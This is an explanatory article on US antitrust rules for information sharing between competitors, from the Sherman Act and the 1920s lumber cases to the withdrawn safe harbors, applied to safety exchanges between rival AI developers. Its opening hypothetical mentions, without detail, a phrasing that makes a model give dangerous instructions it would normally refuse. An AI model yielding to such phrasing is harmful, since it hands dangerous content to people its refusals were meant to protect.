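# The 2023 withdrawal of US antitrust safe harbors for information sharing, and what it means for safety exchanges between rival AI developers

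## How US antitrust law treats rivals who share information

US antitrust law limits what competing companies may tell one another. For nearly thirty years, the two federal agencies that enforce it, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had policy statements describing exchanges of information that they would not normally challenge. The agencies wrote the statements for health care, but companies in other industries came to use them too. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. The withdrawal matters to, among others, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete for customers and staff, but they also have reason to warn one another about dangers in the technology they all develop.

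Suppose engineers at one of these companies discover a way of phrasing requests that makes their model give dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. A rival's model works similarly and probably has the same flaw. The engineers want to call their counterparts at the rival, and the company's lawyers need to know whether antitrust law allows it. The answer depends mostly on the Sherman Act of 1890 and on court decisions about rivals that exchanged information on cardboard box prices, wallboard prices and oil company salaries.

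A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. A safety exchange is the sharing of safety research, incident reports, threat information or evaluation results between rival developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms, including joint testing of models for dangerous behavior, disclosure of incidents and near misses, and trading of safety techniques and ways of measuring safety. The engineers' phone call would fall under incidents. The paper also lists arrangements that go beyond sharing information, such as pooling computing power, setting common technical standards, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause raises a much harder legal problem than the phone call because it is an output restriction, which is an agreement between competitors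 to produce or release less, or to do so later.

### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A violation can be a crime, and the current text, in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, allows fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, and fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

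Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that acts alone does not violate it, even if its rivals watch what it does and follow suit. But it takes very little to make an agreement, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) shows. Eighteen makers of corrugated boxes in the southeastern United States usually told one another, when asked, the price they had most recently charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. They had no price schedule, the contacts were irregular, any company could stop, and the asker could often have found the figure in its own records or got it from the customer. Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, held that this was still concerted action because a company that asked for a price and received it was affirming its willingness to supply one later.

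On that reasoning, a single unprompted warning about a flaw, with nothing expected in return, is weak evidence of an agreement. But a standing understanding that each developer will alert the other would probably count as an agreement, even if unwritten. It would be illegal only if the plaintiff also showed that it restrained trade unreasonably, which courts have two main ways of deciding.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

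Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without any inquiry into their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard case, and agreements to divide markets or restrict output usually get the same treatment. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Container*, explained that the rule rests on the assumption that, for a whole class of conduct, the likely harm plus the cost of identifying the harmless cases far outweighs any benefit those cases might bring.

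Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. A court looks at the market, the companies' power in it, the harm to competition and the competitive benefits the companies claim. This is slow and expensive, but it gives defendants a real chance to justify the agreement. Courts use a shortened version, the "quick look", when the harm would be obvious to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.

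The test a court applies to an information exchange depends largely on what the plaintiff alleges. Sotomayor (2001), then a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, distinguished two kinds of case in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*. In the first, the plaintiff alleges that the companies fixed prices and offers the exchange as evidence, since rivals who keep each other informed can more easily reach a common price and catch anyone who departs from it. If the court finds that they did fix prices, the per se rule applies. In the second, the plaintiff alleges no price-fixing agreement but claims that the exchange itself broke the law by weakening competition, and must prove this under the full rule of reason. Sotomayor refused to treat even a detailed exchange of pay data as a quick-look case, reasoning that the harm from sharing information is not intuitively obvious.

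In *Container*, the majority used some of the language of the per se rule but also analyzed the market, which left lower courts unsure which test applied. Justice Fortas joined the majority but wrote separately that he did not read its opinion as creating a per se rule. The Supreme Court adopted his reading in 1975 and explained it in 1978.

### The two *Gypsum* factors

The explanation came in a case about manufacturers of gypsum board, the panels that line interior walls, who had been phoning competitors to ask what price they were currently offering a specific customer. The eight largest manufacturers accounted for about 94% of national sales. The government treated the calls as part of a price-fixing conspiracy and indicted six companies and some of their executives. The defendants said they had a lawful reason to call, which was to check that competing offers were real. The Robinson-Patman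 Act restricted price discrimination between customers but excused a seller who cut a price in good faith to match a competitor's offer.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that exchanging prices and other information does not always harm competition and can make a market more competitive. Such exchanges are therefore not illegal per se. Courts judge them mainly by the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous, and the Court observed that it had consistently found them unlawful.

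*Gypsum*'s ruling on intent also bears on the engineers' question. The trial judge had told the jury that if the calls affected prices, the law presumed that the companies meant them to. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction and upheld the reversal of the convictions, because a criminal violation requires intent, though knowing the probable consequences is enough. The Court reasoned that the line between illegal and useful conduct in antitrust is often hard to see, and that businesspeople who fear prison for an honest misjudgment may avoid "salutary and procompetitive conduct" near that line. AI developers now express a similar worry.

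The Court also refused to treat the defendants' good reason for calling rivals as an automatic defense. It confirmed that in a civil case either a harmful purpose or a harmful effect is enough, so a plaintiff who proves the effect need not prove a bad motive. It noted that a company can sincerely want to comply with one law while knowing that its calls will probably stabilize prices. By the same logic, a genuine concern for safety would not by itself protect two AI developers whose exchange reduced competition between them.

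The kind of information the engineers want to share helps them much more. Antitrust lawyers worry mainly about competitively sensitive information, such as prices, wages, costs or release plans, which lets rivals predict or match one another's conduct. Engineers can describe a flaw without disclosing any of this, but an engineer who adds that the repair will delay next month's launch has disclosed a release plan.

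### Boxes and salaries

*Container* shows how market structure and the nature of the information combine. The 18 defendants were a minority of the region's 51 producers but shipped about 90% of its boxes. Boxes made to the same specification were practically identical, so companies competed on price. Because customers bought only what they needed in the short run, a price cut would not sell many more boxes and would mostly spread the existing business among the sellers at a lower return. A seller who could see rivals' prices therefore had every reason to match them rather than undercut them. The information was also highly sensitive, since the companies were exchanging their recent prices to named customers. The majority concluded that the exchange had stabilized prices, and that this was unlawful even though prices were falling over the period.

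Three justices dissented, and their objection has some merit. Marshall noted that a newcomer could enter the business for $50,000 to $75,000, and that the number of producers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. He thought small and new companies were as likely to undercut their rivals as to go along with them, and he wanted proof of actual harm. Fortas, concurring, also wanted proof but found enough in the record. Companies that learned a competitor's price usually quoted substantially the same price, and when they stopped exchanging prices, unusually sharp price cuts sometimes followed.

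In *Todd* the companies were buyers of labor. Roberta Todd sued on behalf of current and former Exxon employees. She alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, with 80 to 90% of the industry's revenues and about the same share of its workforce, had shared detailed pay data on their managerial, professional and technical staff in order to hold salaries down. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because such varied jobs are not interchangeable the way boxes are. Sotomayor answered that the companies had made the jobs comparable by matching them to benchmark positions at Chevron and agreeing on percentage adjustments for the differences. Courts ask about interchangeability to find out whether rivals can compare and coordinate, so the companies' work to compare jobs counted against them.

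She then broke the nature of the information down into questions that lawyers still ask:

- How old is it? Past data are safer than current data, and plans for the future are the worst. The oil companies allegedly discussed upcoming salary budgets.
- How specific is it? Courts prefer industry averages. A consulting firm, Towers Perrin, compiled the oil companies' figures, but a company could obtain results for as few as three competitors at a time.
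- Can the public see it? Published pay data might have helped employees to bargain. The companies kept theirs confidential.
- Do the companies also meet to discuss it? These did, at least three times a year, and allegedly gave assurances that they would use the data in setting pay.

All four answers went against the defendants. The appeals court decided only that the complaint, if true, described a violation, not that the defendants had broken the law. It sent the case back for Todd to try to prove her claims.

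Mekki (2023), in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, the speech in which the Justice Department announced its withdrawal of the safe harbors, argued that a large number of participants does not make an information exchange safe. She emphasized that fourteen or eighteen companies is a lot for a market in which sellers or buyers are supposed to coordinate quietly. She also cited *American Column* (1921), in which the Supreme Court condemned an exchange among 365 lumber firms over Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent. Frontier AI developers are too few to defend an exchange by citing large numbers anyway, so industry structure is unlikely to help their case, which would depend mostly on what they tell each other.

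### Who can sue, and what agency guidance is worth

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The Justice Department can bring civil cases and is the only one that can prosecute crimes. The FTC can bring civil cases in court or before its own administrative judges. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Private parties can sue if they say a violation has hurt them, and these businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC's guide to antitrust enforcement.

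Private plaintiffs have a strong financial reason to sue. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss, known as treble damages, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. In the complaint, Todd put the loss to Exxon's staff at $20 million a year, so a complete victory on that figure would have meant $60 million for each year, before fees. According to a US government paper published by the FTC, Congress tripled damages because antitrust litigation is expensive and it wanted private plaintiffs to have an adequate incentive to take it on. A plaintiff generally has four years to file, so an exchange that looked harmless at first may look different by the time someone sues.

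Agency guidance does not bind these private plaintiffs. The withdrawn statements set out "safety zones", conditions under which the agencies would not challenge an exchange absent extraordinary circumstances. ("Safety" here refers to antitrust risk, not AI safety.) Mekki described the Justice Department's guideposts as "ultimately non-binding", and the safety zones as circumstances in which it would use its discretion not to bring a case. Such a promise limits only the agency that makes it. Congress gave employees and customers who claim to have lost money the right to sue, and an agency cannot waive that right. To block private suits as well, Congress would have to pass an exemption, a statute that places the conduct outside the antitrust laws.

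Agency guidance does not bind judges, although they do read it. In *Todd*, the trial judge counted it against the plaintiff that the industry was not concentrated by the measure in the Justice Department's Merger Guidelines. On appeal, Sotomayor replied that a market that was not concentrated by that measure could still be open to collusion, and she relied on *Container* instead.

A safety zone would still have been useful to the lawyers advising the engineers, because it made a case by either federal agency unlikely, including a criminal case, and gave them something to cite in court if anyone else sued. The 2023 withdrawal of the statements removed that reassurance but did not change Section 1 or the decisions that interpret it, so it did not outlaw exchanges that were already lawful under the rule of reason.

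## Brandeis's defense of information sharing among small firms, 1911 to 1925

Commentators often call the officials who made the 2023 withdrawal neo-Brandeisian, after an antitrust movement that treats concentrated private power as a harm in itself and claims descent from Louis Brandeis. Brandeis was a Boston lawyer who campaigned against the trusts, the huge combinations that dominated industries such as oil, steel and tobacco, and he sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. He also thought small competitors should be free to share what they knew about their trade. He argued this most fully in his 1921 dissent in *American Column*, the lumber case that Mekki cited when she announced the withdrawal.

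### Cooperation instead of combination

In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, and Congress began to consider what to do about the other trusts. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce held a long inquiry into how the law should change, recorded in *Control of corporations, persons, and firms engaged in interstate commerce*. Brandeis testified for three days that December, telling the senators that very large companies were less efficient than smaller ones and would not succeed if everyone had to follow fair rules of trade. A month earlier he had written that government should encourage "not combination, but co-operation", in a letter that Winerman quotes in a history of the FTC's origins.

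In a 1913 magazine article, *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, Brandeis described a choice between "regulating monopoly" and "regulating competition". Theodore Roosevelt, who ran for president in 1912, wanted to accept industrial concentration and have a federal commission control it. Brandeis thought no regulator could remove the danger of private monopoly. In his view, companies suppressed competition by agreeing to form a monopoly or by using methods meant to crush a rival, never by being more efficient. Those methods included cutting off a rival's raw materials, spying on it and getting secret rebates from the railroads. He wanted Congress to list the forbidden methods, improve enforcement in the courts and set up a federal board or commission to help.

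The article contains little about what small firms might do together. Mehrotra (2011), in *Book Review. Louis D. Brandeis and the Making of Regulated Competition, 1900-1932*, summarizes a fuller account by the political scientist Gerald Berk. Berk argues that Brandeis learned the value of shared information from engineers and cost accountants at the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Brandeis came to believe that government could turn cartels into cooperative trade associations, whose members would compare costs and learn better methods from one another. The early FTC adopted part of this idea, hosting conferences for whole industries and publishing ways to measure costs.

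Businessmen also promoted information sharing. Alese, in *Information Exchange Agreements*, notes that others have traced the use of trade associations for exchanging information to Arthur Eddy's 1912 book *The New Competition*, which argued that cooperation between competitors tends to work better than competition. Some firms formed "open price associations", whose members told one another what they charged. Phillips, in *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade*, describes this movement less favorably than Berk does, saying that it let associations set prices and allocate markets. An association that did either was a cartel, and in 1921 the Supreme Court had to decide whether the hardwood producers had formed one.

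### How the hardwood plan worked

The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column Co. v. United States* (1921). The American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association ran what it called the Open Competition Plan. Of its 400 members, 365 chose to take part. They operated about 5% of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood. Each of them had to send the association:

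- every day, exact copies of the orders it had taken, with buyers' names, and of its shipping invoices;
- every month, its production and its stock on hand, by kind, grade and thickness;
- at the start of each month, its price list, and after that any new price as soon as it set one.

The association's inspectors checked how members graded their lumber, so that members could compare the same grades, and its auditors could check the reports. A member who did not report received no information in return, and one who failed to report on twelve days in six months lost its membership.

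The association's secretary then sent this information back to the members. Every week they received a list of all sales, with the price and the buyer's name, and a list of each member's shipments. Every month they received each member's production and stock figures and a summary of the prices each was asking.

As written, the plan covered only past transactions and current price lists, with one meeting a month, but members met far more often, holding 49 meetings in various districts between January 1919 and February 1920. Before each meeting they reported on a questionnaire how much they expected to produce over the next two months, whether they planned to shut down, and what they thought the market would do. F. R. Gadd, the association's "Manager of Statistics", used the answers to estimate market conditions. He also wrote forecasts and advice that went out with the sales reports, and members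 discussed them at almost every meeting.

### Why the majority condemned it

Justice John Clarke, writing for six justices, found no express agreement on prices or output, but he thought the plan could work without one. Members would tend to follow their "most intelligent competitors", a phrase from the association's own literature, and the reports would expose anyone who cut prices. Business honor and the fear of punishment by powerful rivals would secure their cooperation. He wrote that "genuine competitors" do not report the smallest details of their business to their rivals or let those rivals audit their books.

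Clarke relied heavily on what Gadd and the members had written. In April 1919 Gadd told members that prices must rise, "as our competition in hardwoods is only among ourselves." In May he warned that "Overproduction will spell disaster", and at a meeting a week later a member called it "suicidal" to run mills day and night. When Gadd asked how the plan was working, one company replied that the first report had led it to raise the price of a special oak item by $6 per thousand feet. Another wrote that everyone with access to the reports brought their prices "to the top".

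In 1919, prices rose by 33% to 296% for varieties of oak and by 60% to 343% for gum. Clarke accepted that prices were rising generally and that wet weather may have held back production, but he concluded that the members' united action had contributed greatly to the increases. He therefore upheld the trial court's injunction. One order in the case, printed in *U. S. v. American Column and Lumber Co*, barred members from discussing prices at their meetings and from using Gadd to circulate predictions that high prices would last.

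Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, found such a decree surprising in a country that valued free speech and knowledge. He thought it would keep backwoods mills ignorant of facts that their large, centralized customers could exploit. He agreed with Brandeis's longer dissent, which Justice Joseph McKenna joined.

### Brandeis's argument and the facts in dispute

Brandeis did not number his premises, but the argument of his dissent runs roughly as follows:

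1. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraint, and restraint means the use of power to limit someone's freedom to trade. A rise in prices is not enough.
2. The Act does not require rivals to compete blindly, without knowing the facts of their trade or having help in interpreting them.
3. Buyers, the public and the government could all see the hardwood producers' reports.
4. Nobody coerced any producer, dealer or consumer, and the members did not limit output or charge uniform prices.
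5. The members were small, scattered mills that lacked facts larger companies already had.
6. If the law stops small firms from cooperating, they may merge, and a merged company may be powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

Brandeis concluded that the plan was not in itself a restraint of trade, and that there was no evidence the members had used it to restrain trade.

The claims about the meaning of restraint and about blind competition are legal claims. The warning about mergers is a prediction, and the rest are claims of fact.

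To show that the plan was open, Brandeis pointed out that the Justice Department and the FTC had received a copy of every report and market letter since it began in 1917. The district meetings were open to the public, and some dealers and consumers took part. Clarke called the meetings only "nominally" open and stressed that the reports went to sellers, whereas the published reports of commodity exchanges also reach buyers. Both descriptions can be true, but Clarke's point seems stronger in practice. A buyer could perhaps have found the figures in Washington, but a seller had them delivered every week, and Holmes could only assume that buyers were working as hard to learn the facts.

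The dispute over coercion was narrow. Brandeis accepted that restraint could work without threats or binding contracts, "through fear or through hope", and that even friendly advice could restrain if it came from someone powerful enough to make it a command. He saw no such power in this case. Clarke did, but he cited no member whom the others had punished for cutting prices.

The evidence on output was mixed. Brandeis noted that mills had run at night where they could, bought tractors at great cost to haul logs out of flooded forests, and ordered new machinery on an unprecedented scale. This is good evidence that members ignored Gadd's warnings, but it does not show why he issued them. Brandeis called the warnings an appeal for "self-restraint" and said there was no evidence of a purpose to curtail production. This is the least convincing part of his dissent, because Gadd was jointly employed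 by competitors and had repeatedly warned them against producing too much.

Brandeis conceded that the data, commentary and conferences might have helped members get higher prices on average than they otherwise could. He thought this was lawful because a combination was illegal for its coercion, not for its effect on the price level. So the two justices would have disagreed about the result even if they had agreed on every fact about prices. Later law did not follow Brandeis on this point. Under *Gypsum*, a harmful effect on competition is enough to establish a violation in a civil case.

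The eastern half of the country had more than 9,000 hardwood mills, many of them far from any large market. The government regularly published figures on grain, cotton, coal and oil, but nobody did the same for hardwood. Large companies could afford their own statistical bureaus, and dealers in the big cities could take advantage of isolated producers. Clarke did not deny that the mills were small and scattered. He answered only that the plan went well beyond supplying the missing figures, because it added an expert who kept recommending harmony.

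He did not answer Brandeis's warning about mergers. Brandeis observed that the Court had recently allowed one company to control half the country's steel industry and another to control practically all of its shoe machinery. He asked whether the hardwood producers might consolidate if they could not cooperate. He offered no evidence that they would, but he had a fair complaint about the law, which allowed one company to hold a far larger share of its industry than these 365 had combined, while forbidding the 365 to share information.

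### How far *Maple Flooring* moved the Court

The Court next considered an information exchange in *American Linseed Oil* (1923). Members of a linseed oil bureau had to report price changes by telegraph, faced financial penalties if they broke the rules, and kept the information from buyers. The Court condemned the arrangement, and Brandeis did not dissent. The arrangement involved secrecy and penalties, two features he had found missing from the hardwood plan.

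Two years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court approved an information exchange among flooring makers. There were fewer flooring makers than hardwood producers, and they had a much larger share of their market, but they exchanged less sensitive information and made it public.

| | Hardwood plan | Flooring association |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 365 companies with a third of national output | 22 companies with about 70% of national output |
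| Sales reports | Each sale, with the price and the buyer's name | Past sales, without buyers' names and, from July 1923, without anything to identify the mill |
| Current price lists | Yes | No |
| Forecasts and advice | Members' production plans, plus Gadd's advice on output and prices | None in the reports |
| Who received the data | Members, with copies to the Justice Department and the FTC | Members, trade journals, the Commerce Department and banks |

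Earlier associations of flooring makers, under the same name, had allotted each member a share of total shipments and had set minimum prices at cost plus 10%, with penalties for selling below them. The new association had dropped both schemes but still circulated estimates of its members' average costs and a booklet of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan, to more than five thousand destinations. The government argued that a member could add the average cost, the freight rate and a customary profit to arrive at the old minimum price. Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, agreed that members could misuse the figures in this way but found no evidence that they had. Their prices were usually lower than those of companies outside the association.

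Stone reasoned much as Brandeis had about the value of knowledge. He wrote that competition does not become less free merely because business "becomes more intelligent" through the free distribution of facts. He accepted that shared information tends to make prices more stable and uniform, but held that this alone was not an unreasonable restraint of trade. He also said associations could openly report costs, production, stocks, freight rates and the prices of past sales.

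But he did not adopt Brandeis's view that the wrong lies in coercion. Concerted action to raise prices or cut output remained illegal even if no one was forced into it. He also did not overrule *American Column*. He explained it as a case in which members had acted together to raise prices and cut output, a finding Brandeis had disputed. He limited the new decision to associations that behaved as the flooring makers had. Carstensen (2020) considers the outcomes of the leading cases consistent, because in each the question was whether the facts reasonably supported an inference of restraint. If that is right, the Court moved toward Brandeis mainly by demanding better evidence before inferring restraint.

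Three justices thought even the flooring makers' exchange went too far. Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justice Edward Sanford believed the earlier decisions against other exchanges applied to it. Justice James McReynolds wrote that anyone who knew "the impelling force of greed" could predict where such arrangements would lead.

### The conditions on his tolerance

Brandeis's reasons show what sort of cooperation he was defending, though he never turned them into a formal test. He had in mind independent firms with no power over the market or one another. Wherever a company or group reached a dominant position, he wrote in the dissent, "restraint necessarily arises". Each firm also stayed free to set its own prices and output. Buyers and the government could see what the firms told one another, and the information helped small producers catch up with large ones.

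Brandeis may not have considered all of these essential. In *Maple Flooring* he joined the majority, although 22 companies made about 70% of the product. That suggests he cared more about openness and each member's freedom than about a low market share. This evidence is thin, though, because he wrote no opinion in the case.

He was much harsher when powerful firms used the same vocabulary. In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis (1913) attacked J. P. Morgan & Co. for defending financial concentration with what they "euphemistically call 'cooperation'". The bankers had argued that large transactions required large banks that worked together. Brandeis saw this arrangement as the "money trust", a few institutions tied by overlapping interests, and elsewhere in the book he endorsed most of the measures that a congressional committee had proposed for breaking it up.

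Some historians see Brandeis's position as consistent. *The Lost Origins of Antitrust* (Magnuson, 2026) attributes similar ideas to the legislators who wrote the early antitrust laws, and argues that they wanted to channel cooperation rather than eliminate it. *Information Exchange among Firms* (2020) contrasts Brandeis with Herbert Hoover, who in the 1920s promoted trade associations to coordinate industry with government support. Brandeis wanted information exchange to keep small firms alive and economic power dispersed, for political reasons as well as efficiency. The same concern appears in his defense of minimum retail prices set by manufacturers, which he thought protected small shopkeepers, and in his 1918 *Chicago Board of Trade* opinion, which upheld a grain exchange's limits on after-hours pricing.

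Brandeis's objection to compulsion lasted into the 1930s. Kirat and Marty point out that he had defended pooling price information but opposed industry codes that bound every company in a sector. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 gave such codes the force of law and shielded them from antitrust suits. In 1935, Brandeis joined the rest of the Supreme Court in striking that system down.

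## The safe harbors of 1984 to 2015 and what they protected

Between 1984 and 2015, Congress and the antitrust agencies created safe harbors that were much narrower than the industry codes of the 1930s, which had sheltered whole sectors from antitrust law. Each safe harbor covered a defined kind of cooperation. Congress passed two statutes, one on joint research and one on cyber threats, which bind courts and private plaintiffs. The Justice Department and the FTC issued policy statements and guidelines, which described only what the agencies would do. The best-known safe harbor for information exchange, Statement 6, was an agency policy on surveys of prices and pay in health care.

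### Why the agencies started with hospitals

The agencies issued their first six health care statements on September 15, 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to reform the health system. Hospitals had complained that they could not tell which cost-cutting arrangements were legal. At the launch, recorded in the Department of Justice's *Press Conference* (1993), Attorney General Janet Reno described three small hospitals in Maine that wanted to share a mobile CAT scanner but had not done so because they could not quickly find out whether it was legal. Anne Bingaman, head of the Antitrust Division, said the rules were scattered across ten years of speeches and letters, so a partner in a large New York firm would know about a letter from February 1985 but a lawyer advising a hospital in Santa Fe might not.

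The hospitals seem to have feared the law more than the enforcement record justified. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1993), the agencies had challenged only eight of well over 200 hospital mergers in five years and had never challenged a joint venture to buy or run expensive medical equipment.

Some hospitals, physicians' groups and drug companies had asked Congress for exemptions from the antitrust laws. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said at the launch that he did not believe in many such requests. Senator Howard Metzenbaum was pleased to solve the problem "without changing one word" of those laws. As a compromise, the statements gave hospitals clearer rules and a promise of answers to most specific questions within 90 days, but let private plaintiffs keep their right to sue. The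 agencies could later withdraw the statements without asking Congress, because Congress had not written them into law.

In September 1994 the agencies replaced the first six statements with nine, adding statements on specialized clinical services, on fee information that providers jointly give to purchasers, and on networks of different kinds of provider. They also widened several safety zones, extending the one for price and pay surveys from hospitals to health care providers in general. In August 1996 they expanded the two statements on provider networks and left the other seven unchanged. In 2011 they issued a separate statement for accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of treating Medicare patients. Its safety zone generally covered groups whose members together provided no more than 30% of any service they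 had in common in a local area.

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission complained in their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) that some people had misread the safety zones as the limits of lawful cooperation. The agencies had deliberately defined the zones by a few factors that were easy to check, so the zones covered only some of the conduct they were unlikely to challenge. They also expected to challenge conduct inside a zone only rarely, in "extraordinary circumstances."

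### Statement 6, condition by condition

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information* sets out the conditions of a safe harbor for written surveys of prices for health care services, or of the wages, salaries and benefits of health care staff. The agencies said all the conditions were meant to stop competing providers from using a survey to discuss or coordinate prices or costs. They did not explain each condition separately, but earlier court cases suggest what each was for.

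A third party had to manage the survey, whether a purchaser, a government agency, a consultant, an academic institution or a trade association. Competitors therefore did not need to see one another's raw figures or meet to compare them. This was a weak safeguard on its own, because a trade association belongs to the competitors. The hardwood producers' association would have qualified, and so would the consulting firm that compiled the oil companies' pay data in *Todd*.

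The data had to be more than three months old. Older figures are less useful for coordinating prices, but a hospital can still use them to see whether its pay has fallen behind. The condition probably worked better for prices that change often than for salaries. Many employers review pay once a year, so a four-month-old salary may still be current.

At least five providers had to report the data behind each published statistic. Suppose only two hospitals of equal size report, and the average hourly wage is $40. A hospital that pays $38 can work out that the other pays $42. If five report, it learns only the average of the other four. The exchange in *Todd* would not have met this requirement, since a company could allegedly obtain results for as few as three competitors.

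No provider's data could make up more than 25% of a statistic by weight. Even with five contributors, an average reveals roughly what one employer pays if that employer has most of the workers in the survey.

Finally, the published information had to be aggregated enough that no recipient could identify what a particular provider charged or paid. Meeting the numerical tests did not guarantee this. A table listing the highest wage in the survey, for example, reveals one employer's actual figure however many others took part, and local managers may well guess whose it is.

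### A survey that fails, and how to fix it

Suppose six hospitals in one city hire a consultant to survey nurses' hourly pay. The consultant uses four-month-old data and publishes a single average, weighted by the number of nurses at each hospital. The hospitals employ 1,000 nurses in total, 300 of them at Hospital A. The table shows each hospital's share of the average in the original survey and in two attempts to fix it.

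| Hospital | Nurses | Original survey | Without A | With G added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30.0% | – | 24.0% |
| B | 200 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 16.0% |
| C | 150 | 15.0% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| D | 150 | 15.0% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| E | 100 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| F | 100 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| G | 250 | – | – | 20.0% |

The original survey meets every condition except the 25% limit, which A exceeds. If A raises its pay by $3 an hour and nobody else changes theirs, the average rises by 90 cents. The same raise at F would increase the average by only 30 cents, so rivals can learn much more from it about A's pay than about F's.

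Dropping A does not help. The five remaining hospitals are enough, but B would supply 200 of their 700 nurses and exceed the limit. Adding a seventh hospital with 250 nurses instead lowers A's share to 24%, and the survey qualifies. The consultant would still have to check each figure separately. If only four of the seven hospitals employed nurse anesthetists, an average for that job would fall outside the zone even though the average for all nurses qualified.

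Falling outside the zone would not in itself have made the original survey illegal. The agencies would have asked whether any harm to competition outweighed the benefits of the exchange. They warned that they were very likely to consider exchanges of future prices or future pay anticompetitive. If a survey led competitors to agree on prices or wages, the per se rule would apply to that agreement.

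The agencies were less strict about information given to customers. Statement 5 let providers jointly give purchasers their current fees, as long as any information the competing providers could see met the Statement 6 conditions.

### How other industries came to use the conditions

The safety zone in Statement 6 applied only to health care, so a hotel chain or software company that met every condition still had no promise from the agencies. But the reasoning behind the zone did not depend on medicine. In 1996 the agencies said they did not intend to treat health care networks more strictly or more leniently than joint ventures in other industries. That remark was about networks rather than surveys, but it made it easier to argue that the same principles applied in other industries.

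Statement 6 also set numerical thresholds, whereas the two *Gypsum* factors gave no guidance on how old the data should be or how many companies were enough. Many lawyers asked to approve pay surveys in other industries used the Statement 6 thresholds of three months, five contributors and 25% as a cautious template.

The agencies encouraged the practice. In October 2016 they published antitrust guidance for human resources staff in all industries. They said an exchange of pay information might be lawful if a neutral third party managed it, the information was relatively old, and the results combined enough sources to keep any one from being identified. These conditions resembled those in Statement 6 but had no numerical thresholds, so employers who wanted a definite threshold still had to use the one written for health care.

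### The 2000 Guidelines

The agencies had by then also published guidance for competitors in any industry. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which they withdrew in December 2024, covered joint research, production, purchasing and marketing. The agencies wrote that a perception of hostility in antitrust law might deter useful collaborations, much as they had said about hospitals seven years earlier. Their method had four steps:

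1. Decide whether the agreement is of a type that always or almost always raises prices or reduces output. If so, the per se rule applies, unless the agreement is reasonably necessary to a genuine combination of the companies' assets or operations that could benefit consumers.
2. Otherwise, look at the agreement's business purpose and at any harm it has already done. Some agreements are clearly harmless or clearly harmful at this point.
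3. In harder cases, define the market and measure the companies' shares. Ask whether the partners can still compete with each other, and whether new companies could enter.
4. If harm seems likely, ask whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve benefits that the agencies can verify, and whether those benefits would offset the harm.

When weighing claimed benefits, the agencies rejected savings that came from an anticompetitive cut in output and any argument based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

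The agencies described which kinds of information sharing concerned them more, but set no thresholds. They worried more about prices, output, costs and strategic plans than about less sensitive subjects, more about current and future plans than about historical information, and more about individual companies' data than about aggregates. They also accepted that research partners might have to share technology and know-how for a project to work, and suggested precautions such as keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration.

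The Guidelines contained two safety zones. The general one applied when the collaboration and its participants together held no more than 20% of each market the collaboration might affect. In the agencies' example, two companies with 6% each run a joint venture that has another 3%, so they qualify with a total of 15%. If a third company with 6% joins, the total rises to 21% and the collaboration no longer qualifies.

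Market share is a poor measure of research that has not yet produced anything to sell, so the agencies used a different test for research and development. They would not challenge a collaboration over its effects on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts were working on close substitutes and had the specialized assets and incentive to do the work. Suppose five companies with similar resources are independently developing a new type of battery. Two of them can collaborate inside the zone because three rivals remain. If a third joins, only two rivals remain and the group loses the zone's protection. A collaboration that included every serious competitor in a field could not qualify.

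Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se or so obviously harmful that the agencies would challenge them without a detailed study of the market. The agencies did not presume that a collaboration outside the zones was illegal, since they thought many such collaborations helped competition or had no effect on it.

### The 1984 Act on joint research

Congress had given research ventures firmer protection in 1984, when it passed the National Cooperative Research Act without a dissenting vote. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production, which gave the law its current name, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress found that year that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation on innovation, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*. In 2004 it extended the law to organizations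 that develop technical standards.

The Act does not exempt joint research from antitrust law. It reduces the risk in three ways, which the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* summarizes:

- Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason. They cannot apply the per se rule to it, even in a suit under a similar state law.
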